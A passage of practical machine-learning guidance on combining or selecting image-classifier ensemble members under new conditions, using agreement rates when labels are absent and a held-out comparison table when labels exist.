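Without labels, a user can still measure how often each pair of members agrees on source images and on the new ones. If these two rates fall along a line across pairs, Baek and colleagues' method gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the new images. If one member's agreement with all the others drops sharply, the user should look at a few of the images where it disagrees before dropping it, since it may be the only one that is right. Equal weights are the sensible default until labels are available, if the members had similar accuracy on source data.

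With labels, the user should split the sample, fit any weights on one part and compare the options on the other:

| Result on labelled images from the new conditions | Option it favours |
|---|---|
| The members' scores are too close to separate | Combine all equally |
| One member is clearly ahead and the equal combination does not beat it | Keep that member alone |
| The combination improves when one member is left out | Drop that member |
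| Fitted weights beat equal weights on images not used for fitting | Use the fitted weights |

The labelled images must come from the conditions in which the models will run. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the network that performed best on pixelated images was not reliably better on blurred ones, so a choice based on images taken in fog may need checking again on images taken at night.
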